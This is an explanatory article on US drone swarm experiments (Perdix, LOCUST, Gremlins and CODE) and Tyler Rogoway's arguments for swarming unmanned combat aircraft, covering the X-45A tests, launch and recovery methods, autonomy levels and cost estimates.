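# Tyler Rogoway on US drone swarm experiments: Perdix, LOCUST, Gremlins and CODE

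## What Rogoway means by a drone swarm

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned aircraft that share information and divide up tasks. Drones that each follow a fixed script or have their own pilot are not a swarm in this sense. Between 2014 and 2021, three US military research offices funded four programs, each working on one part of the idea. Perdix released small drones from fighter jets, LOCUST fired them from tubes, Gremlins tried to recover drones in flight, and CODE produced software that lets several aircraft plan and act together under one person's supervision. In the same period, the journalist Tyler Rogoway argued that swarms would transform air combat and that the US Air Force was neglecting them.

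Rogoway created Foxtrot Alpha, a defence site within Gawker Media's Jalopnik, and then moved to Time Inc.'s car site The Drive to cover defence and aviation, as Adweek reported. There he developed The War Zone (TWZ), and TWZ's *The Team* lists him as its editor-in-chief. He wrote most fully about swarms in a long 2016 essay, *The Alarming Case of the USAF's Mysteriously Missing Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles*. He uses "unmanned combat air vehicle", or UCAV, to mean a stealthy, fighter-sized drone that carries weapons and can strike deep inside defended airspace. He thought the Air Force had apparently passed up the "greatest leap in air combat capability since the advent of the jet engine", and he spends most of the essay explaining why he rated the technology so highly.

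### Three levels of human control

Rogoway sorts unmanned vehicles by how much a person controls them in flight. With a man in the loop, a pilot watches a screen, flies the vehicle by hand and chooses every route and tactic, as crews do with the Predator and Reaper drones. A semi-autonomous vehicle flies on autopilot and follows commands that an operator loads beforehand or sends from something like a desktop computer. It sends the operator a request for approval before a key decision. His example is the Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone. An autonomous vehicle gets no real-time direction, and its software could find and attack a target.

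The same aircraft could operate at different levels of autonomy on different days. Mission planners would decide which actions need a person's approval. For example, the software might steer around a missile battery on its own but need permission to bomb it. Rogoway accepts this arrangement against weaker opponents. Against a strong one, he would let the swarm choose its own targets, because waiting for approval takes time and the radio traffic can reveal the aircraft.

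### The X-45A test

Rogoway's evidence that this could work comes from two X-45A jets that Boeing built with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The X-45A was a tailless, stealthy demonstrator, smaller than an operational unmanned combat aircraft would be. Operators directed it by pointing and clicking in Boeing's DICE control software. The first aircraft flew a 14-minute oval at 7,500 feet on 22 May 2002, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *The X-45A Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Made its First Flight*. In April 2004 an X-45A hit a ground target with an inert 250-pound bomb, and that August one person on the ground controlled both aircraft in flight.

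Rogoway builds on a test flown on 4 February 2005, the program's 50th flight. Two X-45As took off and settled into a patrol pattern, and testers then switched on a simulated threat radar that the aircraft had no plan for. The onboard software classified the threat and compared the two aircraft by position, weapons and remaining fuel. One turned towards the target and sent the ground pilot a request to attack. The pilot agreed, and the aircraft carried out its strike. A second simulated threat then appeared, this time disguised, and the other X-45A dealt with it.

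Rogoway writes that GPS-guided bombs "obliterated" the first site, but the Air Force Flight Test Center lists the weapons as notional, so the flight tested how the aircraft divided the work, not the bombing. The two aircraft flew a harder version of the test in August 2005. Boeing (2005) reported that the software planned a route into a 30-by-60-mile area, the aircraft avoided a threat that appeared on the way, and the software again chose which aircraft would attack based on position, weapons and fuel. The pilot approved the plan at the start and authorised the attack, and the weapons were again simulated.

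Rogoway describes this as semi-autonomous flight, which is where it falls on his own scale. He adds that dozens or hundreds of UCAVs could use the same cooperative decision-making. That may be right, but two aircraft are an easy test of it. There are only two ways to pair two aircraft with two targets, but 720 ways to pair six with six, and every aircraft needs roughly the same data to reach the same answer. The people running the program worried about sharing that data. *Toward an Unmanned Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005) describes communication between the aircraft as the possible Achilles' heel of the whole concept, and says the developers were designing on the assumption that links would sometimes break.

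### How the swarm would work

Crewed fighters of one type all carry much the same expensive equipment. Rogoway proposes dividing that equipment among the UCAVs in a swarm. One might carry an advanced radar, another a receiver that picks up enemy radio and radar emissions, and others bombs, missiles or jammers. The aircraft share their sensor data over a data link, and software merges it into a single picture that they can all use. A UCAV without a radar can then attack a target that another aircraft's radar is tracking.

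Rogoway's example swarm has six aircraft. Three carry weapons and little else, two carry sensors, and the sixth refuels the others and jams enemy electronics. The software would look up a stored response to each threat and assign the best-placed aircraft to carry it out, with some artificial intelligence for complicated cases. It might send two aircraft with small bombs, one jammer, and two more to fake a high-altitude attack against an advanced surface-to-air missile battery. For a weaker site, it might send one aircraft with one bomb or steer the whole group around it.

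The attack on the advanced battery takes five aircraft, so the swarm of six in the other example would have one left over, and at least one of its two sensor aircraft would be flying as a decoy. Rogoway's scheme therefore needs more aircraft than his example has, which makes the price of each one matter a great deal.

The number of aircraft also affects how well the swarm handles losses. If the enemy shoots down a UCAV, the software hands its tasks to the remaining aircraft, and the shared picture gets somewhat poorer. This works better when the swarm loses one of three aircraft carrying bombs than when it loses its only tanker and jammer. For missions that need the most redundancy, Rogoway proposes fitting every aircraft with all the equipment, which gives up the saving he began with.

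Rogoway suggests linking the aircraft with a narrow, directional radio signal like the F-35 fighter's, which is hard to detect or jam. Each UCAV would pass data to the next, in a chain that could reach back out of enemy airspace to a satellite. A high-flying relay aircraft could also join several small swarms into a large one. If the network failed, the aircraft would regroup into smaller swarms or carry on alone. They could also cross the border with two-way communications already off. Rogoway calls this extremely secure but concedes that the aircraft would then lose the benefits of the swarm.

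He expects the swarm to fight other aircraft as well. Several UCAVs spread over a wide area would point their sensors at the same patch of sky from different angles, and the one in the best position would fire a missile with its own radar switched off. The X-45A missions he cites were all against ground targets. General John Jumper, then the Air Force's chief of staff, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2005 that a UCAV able to defend itself against enemy aircraft would cost too much, and that fighters should protect UCAVs instead.

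### Cost and range

Rogoway's figures are estimates from 2016. He writes that the price of one advanced stealth fighter could buy four UCAVs, or even six, depending on how advanced they are. He names no source for this ratio. He also expects savings after the purchase, because operators could train in simulators while the aircraft sat in a hangar. An airframe might then need to last only a couple of thousand flight hours instead of 8,000, and the Air Force could buy fewer training jets.

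The history of the X-45 gives some reason to doubt the low price. The Air Force first wanted a drone weighing about 8,000 pounds. By 2005, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it wanted one weighing 36,000 pounds or more. Darryl Davis, who had managed the program at Boeing, warned that size drives up cost and feared that someone would eventually ask why the same money shouldn't buy a manned aircraft.

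The claim about range is better supported. Rogoway gives UCAV concepts two to four times the combat radius of crewed fighters, and puts the F-35A's radius at about 590 miles. Boeing planned a radius of more than 1,200 nautical miles for the X-45C, the larger successor to the X-45A, which is at least double the F-35A's. Ehrhard and Work (2007), in *The Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration Program*, expected a carrier-based UCAV to strike targets 1,500 nautical miles away without refuelling, when the Navy's crewed air wings were best suited to targets 200 to 450 miles from the ship. These figures were for planned aircraft, but they came from people who had worked on the question independently of Rogoway.

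### Why the Air Force stopped

In 2003 the Pentagon combined the X-45 and the Navy's X-47 in one program, the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS). DARPA handed it to the two services in 2005, and it ended early in 2006. The Navy landed an X-47B on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The Air Force showed no comparable program in public, and in 2012 it dropped the more modest MQ-X before it got past the requirements stage. Rogoway documents this sequence well, then offers three possible explanations: a culture dominated by fighter pilots, a wish to protect the F-35, or a secret fleet that made a public program unnecessary. He allows that more than one of them may be true.

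He is also wrong to write that the UCAV's promise disappeared "without explanation". The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS)* (2006), a budget document, reports that a Pentagon-wide review had recommended ending the program because it "does not directly deliver a combat capability". The Air Force would put its resources into long-range strike, and the Navy would run a carrier demonstration. The decision was not simply the Air Force's. According to *Defense Acquisitions*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO, the Office of the Secretary of Defense terminated J-UCAS, and Congress had already cut the Air Force's funding for it by almost half in fiscal 2005. The official reason also fits Jumper's statements in 2005, when the Air Force was coming to think of the UCAV as a bomber.

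The official reason may not be the whole reason. David Axe, a defence reporter, found people at the time who shared Rogoway's suspicions. Axe's *Who Killed the Killer Drone Redux* (2006) quotes an unnamed Boeing employee from the X-45 program who blames "political, cultural and budget prejudice". Axe's *Who Killed the Killer Drone* (2006) cites an unnamed source who recalls Air Force officials saying off the record that the X-45 might perform too well and make the F-35 hard to sell. This evidence is weak, since both sources are anonymous and their program had just ended. Michael Francis, who directed J-UCAS at DARPA, used to say that it competed with the fighters "only for money". That is a milder version of the same point and easier to believe.

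The evidence for the pilot-culture explanation is mixed. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* calls the Air Force's pilot-centric leadership a "stubborn laggard" on remotely flown drones in earlier decades, though it also reports a massive funding increase in 2024 for autonomous fighters. But Ehrhard and Work recount that between 1964 and 1973, when pilots also ran the Air Force, it flew its Lightning Bug reconnaissance drones on more than 3,500 combat sorties, while the Navy tried the same drone for a few months and gave it up.

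Rogoway's argument for a secret fleet starts from a real aircraft, the RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone built by Lockheed Martin. Observers saw it at Kandahar in Afghanistan in 2007, and the Air Force confirmed its identity to Air & Space Forces Magazine in December 2009. Rogoway infers that Lockheed must at least have tested an armed version, because bombing a fixed point is easier than spying for hours over defended territory. He also asks whether hidden UCAVs had taken over the work of the F-117 stealth attack jet, which the Air Force retired in 2008 without an obvious successor.

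One document from the time supports him better than either argument. Hambling's *Air Force's Secret Drone Program Revealed* (2006) quotes a Pentagon budget paper that splits J-UCAS into a Navy program and "one Air Force classified program". Some work therefore probably continued in secret, though a classified program can end without producing an operational aircraft. The newest argument, in The Strategist's *We've probably just seen the USAF's secret electromagnetic attacker* (2026), is that a stealthy uncrewed jamming aircraft exists and may descend from J-UCAS. It relies on an infrared video of a triangular aircraft and on a 2010 briefing slide that uses different typefaces for active and proposed programs. *New Views Of Massive RQ-180 Stealth Drone Flying Over Greece* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026) also describes a large secret drone, but that one is a surveillance aircraft. The Air Force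 can evidently keep large stealthy drones out of official view for years, but none of this shows that it has armed ones, let alone a swarm of them.

### The four programs

Rogoway's swarm consists of large aircraft. The X-45A weighed 12,190 pounds, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS*, and Boeing planned the X-45C with a 49-foot wingspan. The four experiments mostly used small, cheap drones without those aircraft's stealth, range or bomb load. They can test functions that his swarm would need, but not the aircraft he wanted the Air Force to buy. CODE comes closest to his argument because it was mainly software, and Rogoway expected a swarm's software to move from one airframe to the next and remain in use after each was retired.

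| Program | Sponsor | Main years | Part of the swarm tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix | Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), Pentagon | 2014–2016 | Release from jets |
| LOCUST | Office of Naval Research (ONR) | 2015–2016 | Rapid launch from tubes |
| Gremlins | DARPA | 2015–2021 | Recovery in flight |
| CODE | DARPA | 2014–2019 | Cooperation without constant human control |

More than one writer covered these programs for The War Zone. Rogoway wrote the 2016 essay alone. Joseph Trevithick, now the deputy editor, joined in early 2017, and the site credits him with the Gremlins reports of December 2020, June 2021 and November 2021. The two men share the byline on the 2026 article about the RQ-180.

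## Launching small drones in large numbers: Perdix and LOCUST

Small drones cannot fly far, so something has to carry them close to where they will work and release them quickly enough to form a group. Fighter jets carried and released the Perdix drones. LOCUST (Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology) launched its drones from tubes small enough for a ship or vehicle to carry.

### From MIT to the flare dispenser

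Students in MIT's aeronautics department built the first Perdix in 2010, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*. It had folding wings and could survive a launch force of 300 g. In 2013 the project moved to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where engineers adapted the drone for military use. They kept to commercial parts, many from the smartphone industry, so that each generation could use components that had improved since the last. A new generation came out roughly every six or seven months.

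The sixth-generation Perdix fits in one hand. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* lists a 6.5-inch body, an 11.8-inch wingspan and a weight of 290 grams. The drone can fly for at least 20 minutes at 40 to 60 knots. Twenty minutes at 60 knots covers 20 nautical miles, so a jet has to carry Perdix most of the way to its target, whereas Rogoway's large UCAVs would get there on their own.

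The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which looks for new uses for existing technology, designed Perdix to fit a fighter's flare dispenser. The dispenser normally ejects burning decoys to draw off heat-seeking missiles. Will Roper, then SCO's director, explained in Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet’s Flare Dispensers* (2016) that a streamlined jet has few other places for something expendable. The dispenser has no temperature control, and Roper said hobbyists would not pay for a drone that works at minus 40 degrees.

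The jet ejects the folded drone in a carbon-fibre canister that shields it from the wind. UAS Vision's *Pentagon Office Plans Drone Swarms* describes flights in Alaska in which the canisters came down on parachutes and broke open, and the drones' wings swung out. Roper says in Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD’s Pathfinder to Progressive Projects* that the drone starts its computer as it falls, works out which way up it is, and corrects for small differences in weight between one Perdix and the next. It then looks for the other drones by radio. Many of the early drones were destroyed by the cold or failed to make contact.

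According to SCO, the Air Force Test Pilot School first dropped Perdix drones from F-16s in September 2014, though Air Force Magazine puts the first test in 2015. F-16s and F/A-18s then released the drones during Northern Edge, a 2015 military exercise in Alaska. Perdix flew 90 missions there, including land and sea surveillance, and one swarm had 20 drones. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investing in Game Changing Tech*, Defense Secretary Ash Carter says a jet launched the drones at Mach 0.9. The team could change the software after a mission and fly again the next day.

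### The China Lake test

In October 2016 three Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, a test range in California. The Department of Defense (2017) announced the test the following January and called the swarm one of the world's largest. The drones left the jets' flare dispensers at Mach 0.6, slower than the fastest release in Alaska, and at a temperature of minus 10 degrees Celsius.

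The test probably took place on 26 October, the date given by Air Force Magazine and by USNI News' *Navy Super Hornet Micro-drone Experiment*, which introduces a Navy video of the test. NAVAIR's *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake* gives 25 October. That date deserves some weight because NAVAIR is the Navy command that helped run the test, but a television crew filmed at China Lake for six days, and NAVAIR's writer may have confused two of those days.

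A human controller set the swarm's objectives, and the drones flew together to a series of waypoints, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines*. The video also shows them circling a point. If a drone did not respond within 60 seconds, the testers signalled it to shut down. Roper said that upwards of 90 percent survived the release, so up to ten of the 103 drones in the headlines may not have flown the mission. For the last manoeuvre, the drones used software that the team had written at China Lake in a matter of hours.

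### What "distributed brain", "no leader" and "self-healing" mean

Roper said that the drones share "one distributed brain for decision-making". An operator gives one order to the whole group, and the drones exchange data and divide up the work. SCO compares the operator to a coach who calls a play, such as surveying a field. The drones decide how to carry out the play, but they cannot switch to a different one. On film this would look much like a drone light show, in which every drone follows its own script, until something unplanned happened.

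"No leader" means that the group does not depend on any one drone, so if one drops out, the others carry on. A flock can form without a leader if each member follows very simple rules. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes a computer simulation called boids, in which each simulated bird stays close to the others, avoids hitting them and flies at about their speed. These three rules produce something that looks like a flock, though no bird has a task or a plan.

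"Self-healing" is the most informative of the three phrases because it describes something the team tested, the swarm's response to an unplanned change. The testers removed a drone from its group and checked whether the others detected its absence and shared that information. They also checked whether the swarm recognised a returning drone and gave it a role in the mission again. The drones did not repair themselves. After eight months of data analysis, Roper said SCO was "very pleased" with the software, but he gave no figures for how often it worked.

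Roper also said the software let the drones work as a team "without us telling it what to do". That is true only of how they carried out an order. A person still chose the objectives, and the Department of Defense reported Roper's view that humans would always be in the loop. Perdix therefore falls between two of Rogoway's levels, because the drones flew without manual control or pauses for approval, but people set their mission.

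The accounts of the test mention no weapons or enemy jamming, and Popular Science judged that the drones' decisions were limited to where they flew. The software on the two X-45As handled a harder decision in 2005, when it selected which aircraft should attack. Perdix drones are also much alike, so almost any of them can fill a gap, which is not true of the drones in Rogoway's mixed swarm.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed Duke University's robotics program, told Smithsonian magazine that a swarm has no theoretical size limit. The practical limit is bandwidth, the amount of data the radio links can carry. SCO said every Perdix communicates with every other one, so the number of communicating pairs grows much faster than the number of drones. Twenty drones make 190 pairs, and 103 make 5,253, about 28 times as many. Each drone can broadcast one message to all the others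 instead of contacting them separately, but they still share the same radio frequencies. Jamming would reduce their capacity, and the China Lake test doesn't show how the swarm would have coped.

Cummings thought the test was significant mainly because it happened at all. "There's a lot of animosity toward drones," she said, and hoped the Navy's culture would change. Her comment gives some support to Rogoway's suspicion that pilots held drones back, though he was writing about the Air Force.

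### Perdix after 2017

In September 2016, Roper expected to decide in about a year whether Perdix was ready for the Air Force. He first wanted many more drops from aircraft, because the Air Force would need to know how reliable the drones were before using them to find an urgent target. By January 2017, SCO was looking for companies that could build 1,000 drones that year. A few months later, Roper told Air Force Magazine that the Marines, the Navy and special operations forces were also interested.

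The handover took longer than that. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) still lists Perdix as an SCO project in February 2018. SCO had budgeted $7 million for fiscal 2018 and wanted $10.9 million for 2019 to develop a seventh generation with more endurance and processing power. It did not expect the first flights until fiscal 2019. The money was for federally funded research centres, which suggests that no company was yet mass-producing the drone. SCO was still interested in the idea, since it asked for more than twice as much for Hornet's Nest, a mostly classified project to launch another kind of drone from aircraft.

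It is unclear what happened to the seventh generation. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon proposed cutting SCO's budget by a third for fiscal 2021, to $767 million. That may have hurt Perdix, but a cut to the whole office does not show that the project ended.

### LOCUST and the Coyote drone

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) tested a launcher made of a cluster of tubes that fire drones one after another. Atherton, in *LOCUST Launcher Fires A Swarm Of Navy Drones*, puts the rate at one a second, so 30 drones would take about half a minute. The launcher fires the Coyote, a drone that is three feet long and weighs about 13 pounds, some 20 times as much as a Perdix. Its front and rear wings, rudders and propeller unfold after it leaves the tube. Electronic Design's *Day of the LOCUST* says the Coyote could fly for 90 minutes at 60 knots, covering 90 nautical miles, but could send video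 back over only about 20 nautical miles.

The Coyote is older than LOCUST. Parsch (2006), in *Raytheon Coyote*, a reference page updated to April 2025, traces it to a 2004 Navy requirement for an expendable drone. Patrol planes would drop it from their existing dispensers for sonobuoys, the floating sensors that detect submarines by sound. The Coyote first flew in 2007. Perdix began similarly, with engineers fitting a drone to a dispenser that aircraft already had.

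The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) announced two kinds of demonstration that April. In one, ONR launched Coyotes from tubes. In the other, nine drones flew in formation without a person steering them, though ONR said that a human would always monitor a mission and be able to take control. ONR called the second demonstration "autonomous UAV synchronization and formation flight". SCO uses "synchronized" to mean the opposite of a swarm, and that distinction is reasonable here. The LOCUST drones shared information, but ONR did not report that the nine divided up a task, and Electronic Design wrote that for now it was "a matter of flying in formation".

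ONR planned to launch 30 drones from a ship in 2016, but it is unclear whether it did. A U.S. Navy (2016) photo caption from 17 May that year still calls LOCUST a prototype and uses the future tense for swarm launches. A remark by Alex Ordway, the Navy's test engineer for Perdix, suggests that someone had launched about 30 drones by October. He told NAVAIR that the 103-drone China Lake swarm was more than three times the size of any known launch from the air or the ground. A third of 103 is about 34, and the earlier Perdix swarm in Alaska had only 20 drones, so he probably had another program in mind. It could have been LOCUST, but Ordway did not name it or mention a ship.

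TechRadar's *The $5 Drone Killer* reports that the Navy has since tested a laser, also called LOCUST, against drones. The laser is unrelated to the launcher.

### From swarm member to interceptor

Coyote was in use for longer than either program, mostly in a different role. From about 2017 the Air Force, Army and Marines used it as the basis for weapons that shoot down small drones. The Army's version, ready for use by 2019, had a four-pound explosive warhead and a fuze that set it off close to the target.

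The original Coyote had a top speed of about 80 miles per hour, which is slow for an interceptor. Raytheon, by then its manufacturer, built a jet-powered Block 2 that reaches 345 miles per hour and can turn back and attack again if it misses. Parsch describes it as effectively an anti-drone missile that shares little with the original except its general shape and perhaps its launch tube. In December 2023 the Army announced plans to buy 6,000 of them.

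Raytheon also developed a reusable Block 3. Hughes reports in *Coyote Block 3NK demonstrates swarming drone defeat* that it defeated a swarm of ten drones of different sizes in a test at Yuma, Arizona, in December 2020. Raytheon would not tell Hughes how the warhead worked, but Parsch describes it as a high-power microwave, which can disable a drone without destroying the Coyote. The test team recovered the aircraft and used it again. The swarm was small compared with the 103 drones at China Lake, but the test shows that the Army was already preparing to use the Coyote, which ONR had chosen for its own swarm, against other swarms.

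Raytheon is still pursuing the other roles for the Coyote. Early in 2025 it revealed a version for reconnaissance, jamming and strikes, which it has launched from a helicopter and from an armoured vehicle's missile tube.

### Rogoway on swarms at sea

Two of Rogoway's bylined articles touch on Coyote, but neither discusses Perdix. His April 2021 War Zone article *Adversary Drones Are Spying On The U.S* includes a picture of the Coyote swarm test. The caption describes the Pentagon as trying to catch up after years of neglecting the threat from drones, including by "weaponizing swarm technology for their own uses across the services".

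The article is about other countries' drones. Rogoway argues that many of the unidentified objects US crews reported were drones and balloons, probably Chinese or Russian. US ships and fighters train off both coasts with their best radars running. When a strange object appears, the crews examine it closely, and the object or another craft nearby can record their radar signals, which an enemy could use to design jammers. He points to a CIA operation in the early 1960s that used balloons and false radar signals near Cuba to find out how sensitive Soviet radars were.

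His evidence that some of the objects were drones is fairly good, because The War Zone obtained Navy incident reports that describe multi-rotor drones and missile-like unmanned aircraft far out at sea. His case against China and Russia is weaker, because he relies on motive and on ruling out other owners. He also calls the drones that harassed US destroyers off California in 2019 a swarm, but he allows that they might have flown preset routes, in which case they were not a swarm.

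He distinguishes swarms from other groups of drones more clearly in The War Zone's *The Compelling Case For Arming U.S. Navy Warships With Drone Swarms*, from early 2024. He proposes bolting armoured boxes of launch tubes onto destroyers wherever there is room, perhaps with 12 drones on the bow and 24 behind the missile cells, which ships cannot reload at sea. He estimates that 40 drones, at $50,000 each, would cost the same as one $2 million anti-ship missile. The drones could scout, jam, relay messages and attack even without cooperating, and he treats swarming as a further advantage.

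This is close to what ONR had planned for 2016, and Rogoway includes a LOCUST video. He found it "extremely puzzling" that the Navy was not hurrying to put such drones on its ships. So even if the 2016 test took place, it had apparently not led to a swarm launcher in regular use by 2024.

Rogoway also suggested that Coyote Block 2 interceptors could share the boxes. In March 2025 the Navy announced that it would put Block 2s on some destroyers, along with another company's interceptor, Roadrunner-M. Joseph Trevithick covered the decision for The War Zone. The Navy wanted a cheaper way to stop attack drones than firing full-sized missiles. These Coyotes will defend the ships rather than scout or attack as a swarm.

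## Catching drones in flight: Gremlins

Perdix and the LOCUST Coyotes flew one way and were cheap enough to lose. A drone big enough to carry a good radar or jammer costs much more, so DARPA's Gremlins program tried to make larger drones reusable by having a cargo plane catch them in flight.

### Why bring a drone back

DARPA's *Friendly “Gremlins” Could Enable Cheaper, More Effective, Distributed Air Operations* (2015) describes a plan for bombers, transports or fighters to release a group of drones from beyond the range of enemy air defences. The drones would fly on to scout or jam. A C-130, a four-engined cargo plane, would then catch the surviving drones and carry them home, where ground crews would prepare them for another mission within 24 hours. Each drone would last about 20 flights.

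Dan Patt, who ran the program at the time, placed Gremlins between missiles and ordinary aircraft. Firing a missile destroys its airframe, engine, electronics and payload, while the owner of an ordinary aircraft pays to maintain it for decades. A drone designed for 20 flights would spread its price over all of them without having to last for decades.

The C-130 has to carry the drone home because the drone cannot hold much fuel. Airforce Technology gives the X-61A, the drone the program eventually built, a mission radius of 300 nautical miles if it spends an hour at its destination. If the nearest friendly airfield is 1,000 miles away, only the C-130 can reach it.

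Aircraft had caught things in flight before. The War Zone's *This Is Our First Glimpse of a DARPA Gremlins Drone* (2018), by Joseph Trevithick, lists several examples. In the 1930s, biplane fighters operated from a hangar inside the Navy airship Akron. The Air Force tried carrying small jets on bombers in the 1950s, and Cold War crews snatched spy-satellite film canisters as they came down on parachutes. Unlike the piloted fighters and the unpowered canisters, a Gremlin is a jet that has to steer itself through the disturbed air behind a large aircraft, with a crew a short distance ahead.

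### Choosing a design

DARPA asked companies for proposals in September 2015, with about $15.8 million to spend on the first phase, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Gremlin drone swarms to overwhelm enemy defenses* (2015). The agency wanted a flight demonstration by early 2020. Dynetics, General Atomics, Kratos and Lockheed Martin won contracts in 2016. Dynetics and General Atomics went on to the second phase in March 2017, and Dynetics won the third in April 2018.

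Reports differ on the value of that last contract. Space War's *Dynetics to develop Gremlins UAV system for DARPA* puts it at more than $32.4 million, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019) puts it at $38.6 million over 21 months. Kratos, which had dropped out as a competitor, joined the Dynetics team and built five X-61As.

The X-61A is about 14 feet long, roughly the size of a cruise missile. It weighs about 1,600 pounds with full tanks, roughly 2,500 times as much as a Perdix, and can carry about 150 pounds of sensors or jammers.

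### One flight of an X-61A

The C-130 carries the drone under its wing with the drone's own wings folded along its body. After release, the flight controls stop the drone from tumbling, the wings swing out, and the engine starts cold in mid-air. One operator on the C-130 can control up to four drones.

Dynetics' *Gremlins Air Vehicles* (2022) explains how the flight ends. The operator orders the drone to meet the C-130, and it flies itself to an assigned position behind the aircraft and stays there. Once the engineers are satisfied that everything is working, the drone moves closer to a capture device, which the team calls the bullet, that the C-130 tows below and behind its tail. The bullet works somewhat like the hose and basket that a tanker trails to refuel other aircraft, except that it locks onto the drone and holds its weight. The operator gives a final command, and the system closes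 the remaining distance automatically.

The engine shuts down as soon as the drone is firmly attached, and the C-130 tows it without power. *C-130 Catches an X-61 Gremlins Vehicle in Airborne Recovery Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a video of the capture in which the drone's wings swivel 90 degrees to lie along its body. The cable pulls the drone to a mechanical arm, which brings it in through the rear of the aircraft, where there is room to stow four.

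The recovery equipment rolls on and off the C-130. According to ASDNews' *Captured Dynetics Completes Historic Gremlins Air Recovery Mission* (2021), a crew can install it in under four hours and remove it in about two. An air force could therefore use ordinary cargo planes for the job and return them to other work.

### Two years of tests

Dynetics hoped to catch its first drone early in 2020. It took until October 2021.

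The X-61A first flew in November 2019, staying up for an hour and 41 minutes over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The launch, the wings and the engine start all worked. For the tests, each drone carried a parachute so it could land without a C-130 to catch it. The small first parachute opened, but the main one did not come out, and the drone crashed. In *Watch DARPA’s Air-Launched And Air-Recovered “Gremlins” Drone Take Its First Flight*, Rogoway (2020) reprinted the announcement, in which the company stressed that the operational version would not have a parachute.

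In July 2020 an X-61A drone flew for more than two hours and held its position 125 feet from a C-130. The team had planned to try a catch, but DARPA (2020) postponed it to reduce the risk first. It still intended to catch one drone in October, then two in one flight, and four within 30 minutes by the end of the year.

The October tests did not get past the first of those steps. Three drones flew for more than two hours each, and the team tried nine times to dock them with the bullet but failed every time. DARPA (2020) reported that each attempt came within inches, but that the drone and the bullet moved relative to each other more than the engineers had expected. All three drones landed safely by parachute. Scott Wierzbanowski, by then the program manager, said he was confident of "multiple airborne recoveries" in the next round, which DARPA scheduled for the spring of 2021.

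That round took place in October 2021. Dynetics flew three drones on four flights, and during one flight the C-130 finally caught an X-61A and brought it aboard. AIN's *Gremlins UAV Demonstrates First Mid-Air Recovery* (2021) dates the catch to 29 October. Another drone crashed after its power system failed in flight.

The team also refurbished a drone and flew it again within "24 working-hours", according to DARPA's *Gremlins Program Demonstrates Airborne Recovery* (2021). That could mean two or three days of normal shifts, although Dynetics says the refurbishment took about 24 hours. AIN reports that this was the drone the C-130 had caught, but neither DARPA nor Dynetics says so. If it had landed by parachute instead, the test showed less about the turnaround DARPA wanted, which was for drones brought back inside a C-130.

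The goal was to recover four drones in 30 minutes. The program recovered one, after at least nine failures. Catching four in a row is also harder than catching one on each of four flights, because the crew has to stow each drone and get the bullet back out while the others wait behind the aircraft, burning fuel. After the second crash, Dynetics had only three X-61As left, so it would have had to build another to meet the goal.

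Trevithick, covering the catch for The War Zone, wrote that Gremlins had demonstrated the "general feasibility" of mid-air recovery. That is about right, since Dynetics itself said it still had to show that recovery was repeatable and reliable.

### What a flight would cost

Reuse saves money only if the drones survive long enough. A simple calculation illustrates how much this matters, though it doesn't estimate what Gremlins would really have cost. The price of $700,000 per drone comes from *DARPA Gremlins Program Developing Swarms of Drones* (Ramsey, 2016), which credits WIRED. The life of about 20 flights comes from DARPA's 2015 announcement, which gives no price.

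Suppose that each flight carries the same chance *p* of losing the drone. The first flight always happens. The second happens only if the drone survived the first, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, the third has a probability of (1 − *p*)², and so on up to the twentieth. Adding these up gives the expected number of flights:

(1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰) / *p*

Dividing $700,000 by this number gives the airframe cost per flight.

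| Chance of loss per flight | Expected flights | Airframe cost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $35,000 |
| 5% | 12.8 | about $55,000 |
| 10% | 8.8 | about $80,000 |
| 22% | 4.5 | about $157,000 |

The first row is Ramsey's figure, which assumes that the enemy never shoots down a drone and the C-130 never misses one. The last row uses the program's record of two crashes in nine flights. Nine flights are too few to predict much, the drones were prototypes, and one of the crashes involved a parachute that the operational version would not carry.

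But without a parachute, a drone that could not dock would eventually run out of fuel and crash. In October 2020, that would probably have happened to all three drones. So *p* has to account for missed catches as well as enemy fire, and the savings depend on making the catch very reliable.

The table also leaves out the payload, the refurbishment and, most importantly, the C-130. Hamilton's *Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles*, a study RAND published for DARPA in 2021, compared an expendable drone costing $364,000 with a reusable one costing $496,000 that had more range and landed by itself on the ground. The reusable drone became cheaper after about five days of operations. It stayed cheaper in the long run unless the enemy shot down around 65 percent of the drones on every flight.

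This supports DARPA's case for reuse, but Hamilton found that catching the drones in mid-air was far more expensive than landing them. Hamilton assumed that two people with a truck could collect four drones a day, and that a C-130 could recover the same number. Over 30 years, the two people's pay and the truck come to about $3 million. The C-130 costs $67.3 million to buy and $7.7 million a year to run, or about $300 million over the same period before discounting, roughly a hundred times as much.

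Four drones a day is a low figure for a C-130, since DARPA wanted the aircraft to catch four in half an hour. *The Looming Swarm* mentions up to 16 drones per C-130 in the longer term. At 16 a day, the cost per drone would fall by three quarters but would still be about 25 times as high as on the ground.

A better defence of Gremlins is that the Air Force already owns C-130s and could borrow them when needed. Hamilton tested this by counting only the cost of the extra flying hours. Mid-air recovery then cost about a tenth as much, and the reusable drone became cheaper than the expendable one after about ten days of operations. Landing the drones was still cheaper than catching them in mid-air. Hamilton also considers this method unsound, because somebody has to buy the aircraft and train the crews.

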